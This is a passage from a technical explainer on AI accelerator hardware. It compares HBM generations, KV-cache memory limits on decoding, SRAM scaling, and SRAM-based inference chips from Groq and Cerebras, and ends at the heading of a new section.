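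Stacked memory gets its high bandwidth mainly from the number of its wires rather than their speed. A DDR5 module, the ordinary memory in servers, delivers 51 GB/s at 6.4 Gb/s per wire. An HBM4 stack at the standard 8 Gb/s per wire delivers 2,048 GB/s, 40 times as much, because it has 32 times as many wires and each is 1.25 times as fast.

### From HBM2 to HBM4

The table shows the highest values for each generation, as listed by two Google engineers, Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*.

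| Generation | Interface width | Speed per pin | Bandwidth per stack | Dies per stack | Capacity per die |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2 (2016) | 1,024 bits | 2.4 Gb/s | 307 GB/s | 8 | 1 GB |
| HBM2E (2019) | 1,024 bits | 3.6 Gb/s | 461 GB/s | 12 | 2 GB |
| HBM3 (2022) | 1,024 bits | 6.4 Gb/s | 819 GB/s | 12 | 2 GB |
| HBM3E (2023) | 1,024 bits | 9.8 Gb/s | 1,254 GB/s | 16 | 3 GB |
| HBM4 (2026) | 2,048 bits | 8 Gb/s | 2,048 GB/s | 16 | 4 GB |

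In ten years, the maximum capacity of a memory stack grew eightfold, because a stack can hold twice as many dies and each die can hold four times as much data. Bandwidth per stack grew 6.7-fold. Products often have less than the maximum capacity. For example, Rubin's HBM4 stacks have twelve 3 GB dies, which gives 36 GB out of a possible 64 GB.

Products can also be faster than the standard. Each stack of Rubin's memory has 2,048 wires, each running at 10.8 billion transfers per second. Each stack therefore transfers 22.1 trillion bits per second, or 2.76 TB/s, and all eight together transfer about 22 TB/s.

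NVIDIA first advertised 13 TB/s for Rubin, or about 6.4 Gb/s per pin. Chu and colleagues report that NVIDIA then asked the memory makers for much higher speeds to catch up with AMD's next accelerator. NVIDIA's later figure of 19.2 TB/s corresponds to 9.4 Gb/s per pin, which is still above the standard.

Samsung has shown that the full speed is possible. *ISSCC 2026* (Ahmad, Wong and Nishball, 2026) describes a 36 GB Samsung stack that reached 11 Gb/s at under 1 V and 13 Gb/s at higher voltages. It gives the standard's limit as 6.4 Gb/s, but JEDEC's own announcement gives 8 Gb/s, and only the JEDEC figure produces 2 TB/s.

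### Why memory limits decoding

During decode, the chip must read the model's weights from HBM for every token. A model with 70 billion weights in FP8 takes up 70 GB. Blackwell's memory bandwidth is 8 TB/s, so reading the weights once takes 8.75 milliseconds. A single user can therefore get at most 114 tokens per second.

The arithmetic for a token, 140 billion operations, takes only about 0.03 milliseconds at Blackwell's dense FP8 rate of about 5 PFLOPS.

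Batching means serving several users together, so the chip reads each weight once for all of them. Blackwell can do about 625 FP8 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, and each user needs two operations per one-byte weight. If the chip had to read only the weights, a batch of about 310 users would keep the matrix units fully busy.

Each user's KV cache makes this much harder to reach. Patel and Singh give its size in bytes as

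2 × *L* × *h* × *d* × *n* × *b*

where *L* is the number of layers in the model, *h* the number of key-value heads (the parts of each layer that write to the cache), *d* the length of the list of numbers each head stores, *n* the number of tokens so far and *b* the bytes per number. The 2 is there because the model stores both a "key" and a "value" for each token. LLaMA-3 70B has 80 layers and 8 such heads, each storing 128 numbers. In a 16-bit format, it needs about 0.33 MB per token, or 1.34 GB for a 4,096-token conversation and 43 GB for one of 131,072 tokens.

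The next table adds these caches to the 70 GB of weights.

| Users | Tokens stored per user | Data read per step | Time per step | Tokens/s for each user | Tokens/s in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost none | 70 GB | 8.8 ms | 114 | 114 |
| 1 | 4,096 | 71 GB | 8.9 ms | 112 | 112 |
| 64 | 4,096 | 156 GB | 19.5 ms | 51 | 3,280 |
| 1 | 131,072 | 113 GB | 14.1 ms | 71 | 71 |
| 2 | 131,072 | 156 GB | 19.5 ms | 51 | 103 |

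With short conversations, 64 users together get 29 times the output of one user, though each waits about twice as long for a token. The arithmetic for all 64 would take only about 2 milliseconds of that 19.5-millisecond wait. Two users with long conversations need as much memory as those 64, but together they get fewer tokens than one user with an empty cache. A third such user would not fit in Blackwell's 192 GB. Memory capacity therefore limits how many users can share each reading of the weights, and bandwidth determines how long the reading takes.

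Model designers have shrunk the cache. In LLaMA-3 8B, groups of attention heads share keys and values, so its cache is a quarter the size of LLaMA-2 7B's at the same length. DeepSeek compresses keys and values together, which Patel and Singh say reduces the cache roughly tenfold compared with the original design. Operators can also move inactive users' caches to cheaper memory or flash storage.

Mixture-of-experts models also increase the need for memory. Their weights include many blocks, called experts, and only a few are used for each token. Mixtral 8×7B, for example, uses 12.9 billion of its 46.7 billion weights per token. In FP16, one user's token requires reading about 26 GB, but the chip must hold all 93 GB. In a large batch, different users' tokens use different experts, so the chip reads most of the weights.

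Models that reason at length before answering also build up longer caches. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) argues that developers soon expand models and contexts to fill whatever memory a new chip provides.

### The memory wall

Engineers call the growing gap between arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth the memory wall. At the Hot Chips conference in August 2026, the memory maker Micron said accelerators' arithmetic speed, measured in FLOPS, grows about threefold every two years, while the bandwidth of memory attached beside the processor grows less than twofold (ServeTheHome's *Micron Evolving Memory Architectures for AI at Hot Chips 2026* (2026)). At those rates, the ratio of arithmetic speed to bandwidth would grow at least 7.6-fold in a decade.

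Micron benefits from this argument because it sells HBM, but independent figures show a similar gap. Ma and Patterson report that 64-bit FLOPS on NVIDIA's GPUs rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022 (2.4-fold every two years), while bandwidth rose 17-fold (1.8-fold every two years). Del Sozzo and colleagues' growth rates work out to about 2.6-fold every two years for FP16 FLOPS and 1.6-fold for HBM bandwidth.

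Rubin is a partial exception because its bandwidth rose so much. The wall got worse in FP8, where Rubin can do about 800 operations for each byte read, up from 625 on Blackwell, but it got better in BF16, where the figure fell from 310 to about 180.

### Eight times the area of the GPU

Micron also said that in a package with 12-high HBM4, the memory silicon can have more than eight times the area of the GPU silicon. *Hot Chips '26* (Fireside Alpha, 2026) quotes the speaker as saying that memory makes up about 90% of the silicon in a package with two reticle-sized GPU dies and four stacks for each die. The two figures are consistent, because memory with eight times the GPU's area would make up 89% of the combined area.

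A rough calculation supports them. Each 12-high stack has 13 dies including the base die, so eight stacks have 104. SK hynix's stack measures 12.8 × 11 mm, so each die is at most 141 mm², or 14,600 mm² in total. The dies are probably a little smaller than the finished stack, and at 120 mm² each they would total 12,500 mm². Two large compute dies total 1,600–1,716 mm², so the stacks contain roughly 7 to 9 times as much silicon as the compute dies.

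The same method gives the estimates in the table below for the total area of the main silicon in NVIDIA's GPUs. They assume 110 mm² for each memory die before Rubin and 120 mm² for each of Rubin's, and they leave out interposers and I/O dies.

| GPU | Memory dies, including base dies | Memory area | Memory area relative to compute dies | Memory and compute silicon per watt of chip power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
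| V100 | 20 | 2,200 mm² | 2.7× | 10 mm² |
| A100 | 45 | 5,000 mm² | 6.0× | 14 mm² |
| H100 | 45 | 5,000 mm² | 6.1× | 8.2 mm² |
| Blackwell Ultra | 104 | 11,400 mm² | 7.2× | 9.3 mm² |
| Rubin at 2.3 kW | 104 | 12,500 mm² | 7.8× | 6.1 mm² |

Total silicon per watt peaked with the A100 in 2020, when NVIDIA greatly increased the memory while power rose by only a third. The ratio has since fallen by more than half. The total counts each square millimetre of DRAM and advanced logic equally, though the two differ greatly in power, price and purpose.

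### Three times the silicon of ordinary DRAM

HBM also needs more silicon per gigabyte than other DRAM. Micron says HBM3E needs about three times as much as DDR5. If the ratio is similar for HBM4, Rubin's 288 GB of HBM uses about as much DRAM silicon as 860 GB of ordinary server memory.

Much of the difference comes from the vias and the wider interface, which take up area that could hold memory cells. Patel and colleagues report that SK hynix's DDR4 die stores 0.296 gigabits per square millimetre, while its HBM3 die stores 0.16. HBM therefore needs 1.85 times the area per bit before other losses. Adding one base die for every twelve DRAM dies raises the ratio to 2.0.

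Faulty bonds waste more silicon. If each bond succeeds 99% of the time, all twelve bonds in a 12-high stack succeed 89% of the time, which raises the ratio to about 2.3. Lower yields on the wafers themselves may explain the rest. For the ratio to reach three, HBM wafers would have to produce about a quarter fewer good dies than ordinary DRAM wafers. That is plausible, since Patel and colleagues say all three major manufacturers have much lower yields on HBM, but the density figures are for older generations than the ones Micron compared.

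HBM uses enough silicon to affect the supply of all DRAM. An analyst firm estimates that it will use close to a quarter of the world's DRAM wafers in 2026 (Futurum's *Samsung zHBM Stacks Memory on the GPU*). If each gigabyte of HBM takes three times as much silicon as ordinary DRAM, those wafers will yield about 10% of the world's DRAM, measured in gigabytes.

### Slower density growth and higher prices

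Ma and Patterson warn that DRAM density is growing more slowly than before. Dies of 8 gigabits appeared in 2014, and quadrupling that capacity will take more than ten years, while earlier fourfold gains took three to six. Annual growth has fallen from 26–59% to less than 15%.

Denser dies accounted for nearly all of the 3.5-fold gain in HBM per watt from TPU v2 to Ironwood. If density grows more slowly, designers must add more dies to keep raising capacity, and those dies use power, take up space and cost money.

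Memory density is still growing. At the Computex trade show in 2026, SK hynix previewed a 12-high stack of HBM4E, the next version of HBM4, with 48 GB instead of 36 (Wccftech's *SK Hynix Previews HBM4E Memory at Computex* (2026)). The company began shipping 12-high samples in June, with speeds of up to 16 Gb/s per pin, according to Evertiq's *SK hynix ships samples of 12-layer next-gen HBM4E* (2026). At that speed, eight of these stacks would provide 384 GB of memory and about 33 TB/s of bandwidth.

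HBM has also become more expensive relative to ordinary DRAM. Ma and Patterson found that HBM's price per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth both rose 35% between 2023 and 2025. Between 2022 and 2025, DDR4's price fell 46% per gigabyte and 55% per unit of bandwidth. They attribute HBM's rise to taller stacks and denser dies, which are harder to manufacture and package.

The evidence for these prices is thin. The HBM figures come from a 2024 report by the investment bank Citi, so the 2025 values must be forecasts. The DDR prices come from a collection by John McCallum that ends in 2024. DDR4 is an old standard, and the two periods start in different years.

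Ma and Patterson note that all memory prices surged in 2026, though they expect the earlier trends to continue in the long run. Chu and colleagues observed in February 2026 that the price gap between HBM and ordinary DRAM had narrowed, because ordinary DRAM had become much more expensive while long-term contracts kept HBM prices steadier.

### Alternatives to more HBM

Ma and Patterson argue that today's accelerators, which have huge compute dies and are designed for as many FLOPS as possible, are poorly suited to decoding. They recommend that researchers work on memory and communication instead. One of their proposals is high-bandwidth flash, a stack like HBM but made from the flash memory used for storage. SanDisk first proposed it, and SK hynix later joined the development. Ma and Patterson give these approximate figures, and the per-watt columns are calculated from them.

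| Memory | Capacity | Read bandwidth | Power | Capacity per watt | Bandwidth per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One flash stack | 512 GB | 1,638 GB/s | Under 80 W | Over 6.4 GB | Over 20 GB/s |
| One HBM4 stack | 48 GB | 1,638 GB/s | 40 W | 1.2 GB | 41 GB/s |
| One DDR5 module | 64 GB | 51 GB/s | 12 W | 5 GB | 4 GB/s |
| One LPDDR5 module (low-power DRAM) | 16 GB | 51 GB/s | 3 W | 5 GB | 17 GB/s |

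The flash stack stores over five times as much data per watt as HBM4, but may deliver only half the bandwidth per watt. Each read takes microseconds and returns at least 4,096 bytes, and repeated writes wear out the memory. The stack would suit weights, which stay fixed while a model is in use, much better than a KV cache, which grows with every token.

Reading the whole flash stack once would take about 0.3 seconds, so a model that filled it and used every weight would produce only about three tokens per second for each user. A mixture-of-experts model would benefit more from the flash because it reads only part of its weights for each token.

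A second approach is to move some of the processing closer to the memory. Manufacturers can put small processors on the DRAM dies, which gives five to ten times the usual bandwidth per watt. But software must split the model into pieces of 32–64 MB that rarely communicate. Ma and Patterson prefer processors on separate dies close to the memory. These improve bandwidth per watt by only two to five times, but each can work on 16–32 GB. The logic also performs better, because the manufacturer can use a process designed for logic instead of DRAM.

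They also suggest stacking memory and logic vertically. Putting processors into HBM's existing base die would leave bandwidth unchanged but use a third to a half of the power, because data travels a shorter distance. Wider vertical connections could also increase bandwidth. Decoding needs little arithmetic per byte, so the logic could run at a low voltage and clock speed to limit heat.

Decoding sends many small messages between chips, so shortening the network delay helps more than adding bandwidth. For their remaining proposal, Ma and Patterson suggest networks with fewer steps between chips, and switches that combine results on the way. These are research proposals, and Ma and Patterson do not test any complete system built this way.

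### Logic in the base die

Memory makers used to make HBM's base die on the same process as the DRAM. With HBM4, Samsung moved it to a 4 nm logic process and SK hynix to TSMC's older N12 process, according to Ahmad and colleagues. Micron still uses an in-house process. Samsung's newer base die helped it lower the interface voltage from 1.1 to 0.75 V, which would cut the switching energy of the same signals by about 54%.

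The change makes it harder to say how much logic an accelerator contains. Eight base dies of about 120 mm² add 960 mm² to a Rubin package. Counting them as logic raises Rubin's logic area at 2.3 kW from 0.70 to 1.1 mm² per watt, about the same as Blackwell Ultra's without its base dies. That figure overstates Rubin's logic, though, because most of a standard base die is passive wiring, as Samsung's engineers point out (ServeTheHome's *Samsung Evolving HBM Base Die at Hot Chips 2026* (2026)).

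Samsung wants to fill that space with circuits that now sit on the processor, starting with the memory controller, which schedules reads and writes. The base die could also contain sensors, connections to additional memory, spare SRAM to replace faulty memory cells and, eventually, small processors. Such designs are called custom HBM, because the base die differs between customers while the DRAM dies above it stay the same.

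In August 2026, NVIDIA announced a version called NVHBM, with its own memory controller in the base die. NVIDIA claims up to 30% more bandwidth and 15% lower memory power than standard HBM4E, with up to 25% more area available on the compute die. It plans to use the technology in its future GPUs.

According to NVIDIA's more detailed description, the new design reduces the area for the memory interface and its supporting circuits by up to 67%. SemiAnalysis estimates that these circuits take up about 16% of Rubin's GPU die area, so the same reduction would free about 11% of the die, less than half of the advertised 25%. The 25% figure may include room for the compute die to expand into space freed elsewhere in the package, which NVIDIA also describes, but a die already at the reticle limit could not expand.

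NVIDIA also says the power saving could allow 15,000 more accelerators in a 1-gigawatt data centre, assuming 2,000 W each. A gigawatt could supply 500,000 such chips if nothing else needed power, so the gain is 3%. That gain implies a saving of about 58 W per chip, which is 15% of the memory's power if the memory draws roughly 390 W.

These claims are hard to test for now. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia custom 'NVHBM' promises 30% higher bandwidth, 15% lower power* reports that NVIDIA is offering the memory only to partners who connect custom chips to its systems. The only partner NVIDIA has named is Amazon's chip division, and TechRadar's *Nvidia unveils custom high-bandwidth memory promising higher bandwidth and lower power use* reports that Amazon has not said which chip will use it. HBM4E, the baseline for comparison, was still at the sample stage.

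### Why taller stacks are hard to build

A memory stack must be level with the logic die beside it so that a cold plate can touch both, which limits its height even as manufacturers add dies. The logic die comes from a wafer 775 µm thick, so JEDEC set 775 µm as the limit for HBM4, up from 720 µm for earlier generations. With twelve DRAM dies and a base die, each layer has 60 µm on average, including the gap between layers. With sixteen DRAM dies it has 46 µm, and with twenty it has 37 µm.

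Tom's Hardware's *SK hynix pushes hybrid bonding HBM5 as AI memory hits 775-micron ceiling* (2026) reports that the dies in SK hynix's 16-high HBM4 are around 50 µm thick. The average must be somewhat lower, because sixteen 50 µm dies would measure 800 µm, which is over the 775 µm limit. The gaps between the dies are half the height of those in the 12-high version. Thin dies warp and break more easily, and small misalignments that are harmless in a short stack add up in a tall one.

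The base die contains the stack's busiest circuits and is at the bottom, so its heat must pass through every DRAM die and bonding layer above it to reach the cold plate. At 4 pJ per bit, each of Rubin's stacks produces about 88 W at full speed, or at least 0.6 W per square millimetre. That is less than half the average for the compute dies if all of the package's power is assigned to them, but DRAM tolerates heat less well than logic. Patel and colleagues report that HBM faults are the leading cause of GPU failures in data centres.

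The heat is also becoming more concentrated. Samsung expects power density to rise from 0.5 to over 2 W per square millimetre between HBM4E and HBM5, as it packs faster interface circuits into a smaller area. Samsung and SK hynix plan to add blocks of heat-conducting material above these hotspots. SK hynix aims to cut thermal resistance by more than 30%, but says it cannot add the blocks to any generation already in design.

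Memory makers currently join the dies in two ways. SK hynix places all the dies, melts the solder in one step and fills the gaps with resin. Samsung and Micron put a film between the dies and bond each layer with heat and pressure. Patel and colleagues say the resin conducts heat better, but according to ServeTheHome's notes from SK hynix's own talk, the film does.

Hybrid bonding needs no solder, so it would remove the gaps, leave more height for silicon and help heat escape. But the copper pads must sit within a few nanometres of the right depth, and manufacturers would have to repeat the process for every layer. Wccftech reports that SK hynix has verified a 12-die stack made this way and is working to raise its yield, but does not expect to use the method before HBM5. *HBM hybrid bonding delayed by 300°C heat and CMP dishing* (Chiang, 2026) reports that cost and process control could delay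 it further.

The industry is also discussing a higher limit of 825–900 µm for 20-high stacks, which would again reduce the need for hybrid bonding. Processors would then have to be cut from thicker wafers, which existing equipment cannot handle, or sit on a raised base. Raising the processor would lengthen the wires to the memory and make silicon bridges harder to use.

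## Why has on-chip SRAM grown slowly, and when is it worth the area?

On-chip SRAM has grown slowly because its cells have hardly shrunk since TSMC's 5 nm process, while logic has kept getting denser. Large matrix multiplications also need little SRAM, so designers of training chips have used most of the extra area for other things. More SRAM is worth the area mainly when a chip has to generate text very quickly for a few users. NVIDIA now sells such a chip, based on a design by the start-up Groq, but a large model needs hundreds or thousands of them.

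### Six transistors for one bit

An SRAM cell stores its bit in two inverters, circuits that turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. Each inverter's output feeds the other's input, so the pair keeps its state as long as it has power. An inverter has a pull-up transistor, which connects its output to the supply voltage, and a pull-down transistor, which connects its output to ground. Two more transistors, the pass-gates, connect the cell to a pair of wires called bitlines, which it shares with the other cells in its column. The cell therefore has six transistors, while a DRAM cell needs only one transistor and a capacitor.

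To read a cell, the memory charges both bitlines and switches on the pass-gates. The side of the cell that holds a 0 drains its bitline slightly, and an amplifier detects the difference. To write, a driver forces one bitline to 0 strongly enough to flip the cell.

Weak pass-gates make a read less likely to flip the bit by accident, but they also make writing harder. *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm* (LaPedus, 2025) quotes Intel engineers on this trade-off. In finFETs, which TSMC used down to 3 nm, a transistor's strength depends on its number of vertical fins. That number must be whole, so designers had few strength ratios between transistors to choose from. The nanosheet transistors of the 2 nm generation can have any width.

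Logic kept shrinking partly because designers found ways to use fewer fins per transistor, but the densest SRAM cells already used only one fin per transistor. Smaller transistors also vary more at random, which can make some cells fail. A 128 MiB memory has more than a billion cells, so a failure rate of one in a million would leave about a thousand bad bits.

### Cell sizes from 7 nm to 2 nm

| TSMC process | Area of one cell | Density of a whole array |
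|---|---|---|
| 7 nm | 0.027 µm² | 25.0 Mb/mm² |
| 5 nm | 0.021 µm² | about 32 Mb/mm² |
| 3 nm, first version (N3B) | 0.0199 µm² | about 34 Mb/mm² |
| 3 nm, main version (N3E) | 0.021 µm² | about 32 Mb/mm² |
| 2 nm | 0.021 µm² | 38.1 Mb/mm² |

The 5 nm and 3 nm cell sizes come from WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022* (2022), which also estimated the corresponding densities. According to the article, overall transistor density rose by a factor of 1.6–1.7 from 5 nm to 3 nm, while the SRAM cell shrank by 5% or not at all. In its example of a chip with 10 billion transistors, 40% of them in SRAM, the SRAM takes up 18% of the area at 16 nm and almost 30% at 3 nm.

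The 2 nm figures are from TSMC's *Memory*, a summary of its research. Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all* gives a smaller 2 nm cell, 0.0175 µm², but TSMC's own figure is more reliable. Intel's competing 18A process also has a 0.021 µm² cell.

TSMC made its 2 nm SRAM arrays about 10% denser than the previous generation's by shrinking the circuits around the cells. Each column needs amplifiers and write drivers. Nanosheet transistors leak less relative to the current they carry when on, so up to 512 cells can share a bitline, up from 256, and the same number of cells needs fewer of these circuits. Jones (2025), in *IEDM 2025*, calculates that cells filled 67.5% of an array at 7 nm and 80% at 2 nm. This kind of gain will run out, because cells can't fill more than 100% of an array.

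Geoffrey Tate, chief executive of the chip company Flex Logix, said in Semiconductor Engineering's *SRAM scaling issues and what comes next* that his customers using advanced processes all complain about the difference.

### How much area does the memory need?

The main on-chip store in Google's training TPUs only quadrupled in eight years, from 32 MiB in TPU v2 to 128 MiB in Ironwood, despite much larger dies. Jouppi and colleagues attribute this to slow growth in SRAM density. The figures exclude some smaller memories, such as the 2.5 MiB in each SparseCore.

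Denser cells account for nearly all of the fourfold growth. TPU v2 used a 16 nm process, for which WikiChip Fuse's example implies a cell of about 0.075 µm², so its 32 MiB needed about 20 mm² of cells. Ironwood's 128 MiB needs about 23 mm² at 0.021 µm² per cell. Google has given this memory hardly any more area than it did in 2017, although 23 mm² is less than 2% of two reticle-sized dies. SRAM has shrunk more slowly than logic, but Google also chose not to give it a larger share of the chip.

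The table shows the area for larger amounts of SRAM. The last column uses the densities of TSMC's 3 nm and 2 nm arrays. A fast memory divided into many separate banks would need more area.

| Amount of SRAM | Cells alone, at 0.021 µm² | Cells with their array circuits |
|---|---|---|
| 128 MiB (Ironwood) | 23 mm² | 27–32 mm² |
| 384 MiB (TPU 8i) | 68 mm² | 81–97 mm² |
| 44 GB (Cerebras's wafer) | 7,400 mm² | 8,800–10,600 mm² |
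| 288 GB (as much as Rubin's HBM) | 48,000 mm² | 58,000–69,000 mm² |

Replacing Rubin's HBM with SRAM would take more silicon than Cerebras's wafer-sized processor, which covers 46,225 mm². The SRAM would need about five times the area of the HBM stacks, all of it made on an advanced logic process, and it would leak current constantly.

### When more SRAM helps

For large matrix multiplications, a few megabytes of SRAM are enough to keep the matrix units busy. A chip calculates the result one square block at a time. For a block *b* numbers wide, each step fetches *b* numbers from each matrix and does *b*² multiplications and *b*² additions. In BF16, that is 2*b*² operations for 4*b* bytes, or *b*/2 operations per byte. Ironwood can do about 316 BF16 operations in the time HBM takes to deliver one byte, so the block needs to be about 630 numbers wide. Its running sums, at four bytes each,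 take up 1.6 MB.

The rest of Ironwood's 128 MiB is useful for holding intermediate results and data that the chip fetches in advance. But tripling the total would do little for the large multiplications that dominate training, which is probably why Google's newest training chip, TPU 8t, still has 128 MB.

During decode, the chip uses each number it reads from memory only a few times, so a larger block doesn't help. SRAM helps only if the data stays in it from one token to the next. Gupta and Mugazambi write that Google tripled the SRAM in TPU 8i, to 384 MB, so that more of the KV cache could stay on the chip and the cores would idle less.

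The SRAM on one TPU 8i chip can hold the key-value cache for only a small part of a long conversation. By Patel and Singh's formula, a 16-bit cache for LLaMA-3 70B takes 0.33 MB per token, so the SRAM would hold about 1,200 tokens even if nothing else used it. A cache for 131,072 tokens would fill the SRAM of more than 100 chips. However, Google connects up to 1,024 active TPU 8i chips in a pod, and many models have more compact caches.

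The benefit is also much larger when many chips share a model. Suppose LLaMA-3 70B has 70 GB of FP8 weights and a 43 GB cache. A single TPU 8i would take 13 milliseconds to read all of this from HBM once. Keeping 256 MiB of it in the additional SRAM would save 0.03 milliseconds, or 0.2%. If 64 chips split the data equally, each would take 0.21 milliseconds to read its share, and saving the same 0.03 milliseconds would cut that time by 15%. The extra SRAM, which takes up roughly 54–64 mm² per chip, is therefore worth the area in large groups of chips that serve users who want fast answers, but not in a chip that works alone.

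### Keeping the whole model in SRAM

Groq and Cerebras took this idea further and designed chips that keep all the weights in SRAM. SRAM can supply data very quickly because a chip contains thousands of small arrays that can all be read at once over short wires. In Cerebras's WSE-3, the processor in its CS-3 system, each of the 900,000 cores has about 49 KB of SRAM. If each core reads about 23 GB/s, the whole wafer reaches 21 PB/s, roughly 1,000 times Rubin's HBM bandwidth.

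Groq's language processing unit (LPU) has no caches, and its compiler decides in advance when every piece of data moves within the chip and between chips. This saves control circuits and makes timing and power predictable. According to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA's Groq 3 LPU Accelerators for Heterogeneous AI Compute* (2026), the newest system can request current from its voltage regulators before needing it, which cuts voltage droop by 60%.

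The table shows how many chips it takes to hold the 140 GB of 16-bit weights in a 70-billion-weight model. "Full reads per second" is bandwidth divided by capacity, which is how many times a chip could read its entire memory in a second.

| Accelerator | Memory for weights | Bandwidth | Full reads per second | Chips for 140 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | 80 GB HBM | 3.35 TB/s | 42 | 2 |
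| NVIDIA Rubin | 288 GB HBM | 22 TB/s | 76 | 1 |
| Groq, first generation | 0.23 GB SRAM | 80 TB/s | 350,000 | 609 |
| Groq LP30 | 0.5 GB SRAM | 150 TB/s | 300,000 | 280 |
| Cerebras CS-3 | 44 GB SRAM | 21,000 TB/s | 480,000 | 4 |

When a model fills the memory of a group of chips and they all read at once, they can generate at most one token for a single user each time they read their full memory. The SRAM designs raise this limit on tokens per second several thousandfold, but they need more chips or far larger ones.

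### The xPU-athalon comparison

*The xPU-athalon*, an April 2026 study by Golden and colleagues, is the broadest independent comparison of these designs. It covers NVIDIA's A100 and H100, AMD's MI300X, Google's TPU v5e, Intel's first Gaudi, Cerebras's CS-3, SambaNova's SN-40 and Groq's first-generation chip. The researchers compared specifications, then ran models and small test programs on the hardware they could get, including one CS-3 and a rack of 72 Groq chips. They had to use Groq's and SambaNova's online services for some language models. They estimated the effect of larger batches with a mathematical model.

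Groq's chip had 0.11 times the H100's peak FLOPS per square millimetre, SambaNova's had 0.40 times, and the CS-3 was about level. These figures probably exaggerate the gap for Groq and SambaNova, because the study's table gives no number formats and its 1,979 TFLOPS for the H100 is twice the dense 16-bit rate. Using the dense rate would raise Groq to about 0.22 and SambaNova to 0.8. Groq's chip also uses an old 14 nm process.

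A newer process has not closed the gap, though. The LP30 has about 1.2 PFLOPS of FP8 on a die close to the reticle limit. Its FP8 rate per square millimetre of compute die is about a seventh of Rubin's dense rate.

The LP30 can still be faster for a single user because decoding needs only two operations per 8-bit weight. The LP30 can do about 8 operations for each byte it reads from SRAM, and Rubin can do about 800 for each byte it reads from HBM, so extra FLOPS would not help either chip produce that user's next token sooner.

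Communication between chips takes away much of the speed advantage. Suppose 609 first-generation Groq chips split every layer of the 70-billion-weight model. Each could read its share of the weights in 2.9 microseconds, compared with 21 milliseconds for each of two H100s. But the chips must combine their results about twice per layer, or about 160 times for 80 layers. At one microsecond each, these exchanges would take 160 microseconds, more than 50 times as long as reading the weights. The same delay would add less than 1% to the H100s' time.

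Golden and colleagues found the same problem when they modelled Llama-3.1-70B for one user with a 128,000-token context. When they assumed communication took no time, Groq offered one of the best combinations of speed and energy per token in decode. When they included communication time, other accelerators did better.

With the smaller Llama-3.1-8B and few users, the SRAM designs had an advantage. Time per token was 23% of the H100's on the CS-3, 30% on Groq and 49% on SambaNova. Groq was therefore about three times as fast as the H100, a much smaller gap than the ratio of their bandwidths. At larger batch sizes, the H100, MI300X, TPU v5e and SambaNova offered better trade-offs because they could reuse each weight for many users.

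The energy results are mixed. The CS-3 draws 80% of its TDP when idle, compared with 20% for the NVIDIA and AMD GPUs, so it had to be busy 34% of the time to match the energy per token of a 32-GPU H100 cluster. The study also reports that moving a byte 161 mm across the wafer takes about 34,000 times less energy than sending it between H100s. That factor is hard to believe, and the printed formula for energy divides power by time when it should multiply them.

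Software was another obstacle. Getting a LLaMA model to run on nine Groq racks took about a year and a half, and the only versions that worked were those Groq's engineers had compiled by hand.

### NVIDIA's Groq racks

NVIDIA licensed Groq's technology and hired most of its team in a deal worth $20 billion. In August 2026 NVIDIA announced that the resulting system, Groq 3 LPX, was in full production, with Nebius as its first cloud customer. Downing (2026) reports in *Former Groq engineers sue board over $20 billion Nvidia deal* that Groq itself now plans to deploy LPX racks.

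An LPX rack has 256 LP30 chips, which together provide 128 GB of SRAM, about 40 PB/s of bandwidth and 315 PFLOPS of FP8. A model with a trillion 8-bit weights would need 2,000 chips, or about eight racks. Four Rubin GPUs have enough HBM for the same weights.

NVIDIA therefore combines the two types of chip. In NVIDIA's *Transcript* (2026) of its March keynote, Jensen Huang, then chief executive, said that high throughput needs FLOPS and low latency needs bandwidth, and that the two compete for the same chip area. Rubin GPUs process the prompt, store the KV cache and do the attention calculations, which read that cache. The LPUs hold the weights of the feed-forward layers, which make up most of a typical model, and compute those layers in each decoding step. The drawback is that data must cross between the racks for every layer. In another arrangement, each rack keeps its own cache and the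 racks exchange only draft tokens, which are guesses at the next words that a larger model then checks.

In a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, LPX produced 3,400 tokens per second on Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model, with a 100,000-token context. NVIDIA says this was four times as fast as the nearest alternative. Each token took about 290 microseconds on average. The rack's SRAM, at full bandwidth and one byte per weight, could deliver all 31 billion weights in less than one microsecond, so its peak bandwidth was not the limit even at this speed. Most of the time probably went on communication, attention over the long context and waiting for earlier layers to finish.

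LPX makes sense for operators only if customers will pay for speed. ServeTheHome reports that adding LPUs raised performance up to fivefold at the highest speeds per user, but that Rubin GPUs alone were more efficient when only total output mattered. Huang recommended using Rubin alone for mostly high-throughput work, and adding Groq chips to perhaps a quarter of a data centre if much of the work was coding or other high-value tasks. The next version, LP35, will support NVFP4, which would let the same SRAM hold nearly twice as many weights.

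### SRAM above or below the logic

A separate SRAM die can add memory without taking area from the compute die. In 2022 AMD began bonding a cache die on top of some of its processors, a technique it calls 3D V-Cache. The cache die can also use an older, cheaper process with little loss of density, since an SRAM array at 7 nm holds almost 80% as much per square millimetre as one at 3 nm.

A die on top of the logic also sits between the logic and its cooler. Putting the SRAM underneath avoids this, and AMD has since done so in some desktop processors. Its MI300X accelerator also has 256 MB of cache in the base dies below its compute dies. But when the SRAM is underneath, the logic's power and external signals must pass through the SRAM die, and the vertical connections take up some of that die's area.

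Two 800 mm² SRAM dies, one for each of Rubin's compute dies, could hold about 6–8 GB on a 3 nm or 2 nm process. That would be enough for about 20,000 tokens of LLaMA-3 70B's 16-bit cache, but it is less than 3% of Rubin's HBM capacity. If half of the roughly 10 million connections that fit on each die carried data at 1 Gb/s, each die could deliver around 600 TB/s, four times the LP30's bandwidth.

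Adding two stacked SRAM dies to Rubin would double its logic-process silicon from about 0.7 to 1.4 mm² per watt, if total power stayed at 2.3 kW. The added silicon would do no arithmetic, and its leakage would leave less power for the compute dies.

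## What do specialised cores add for their area and power?

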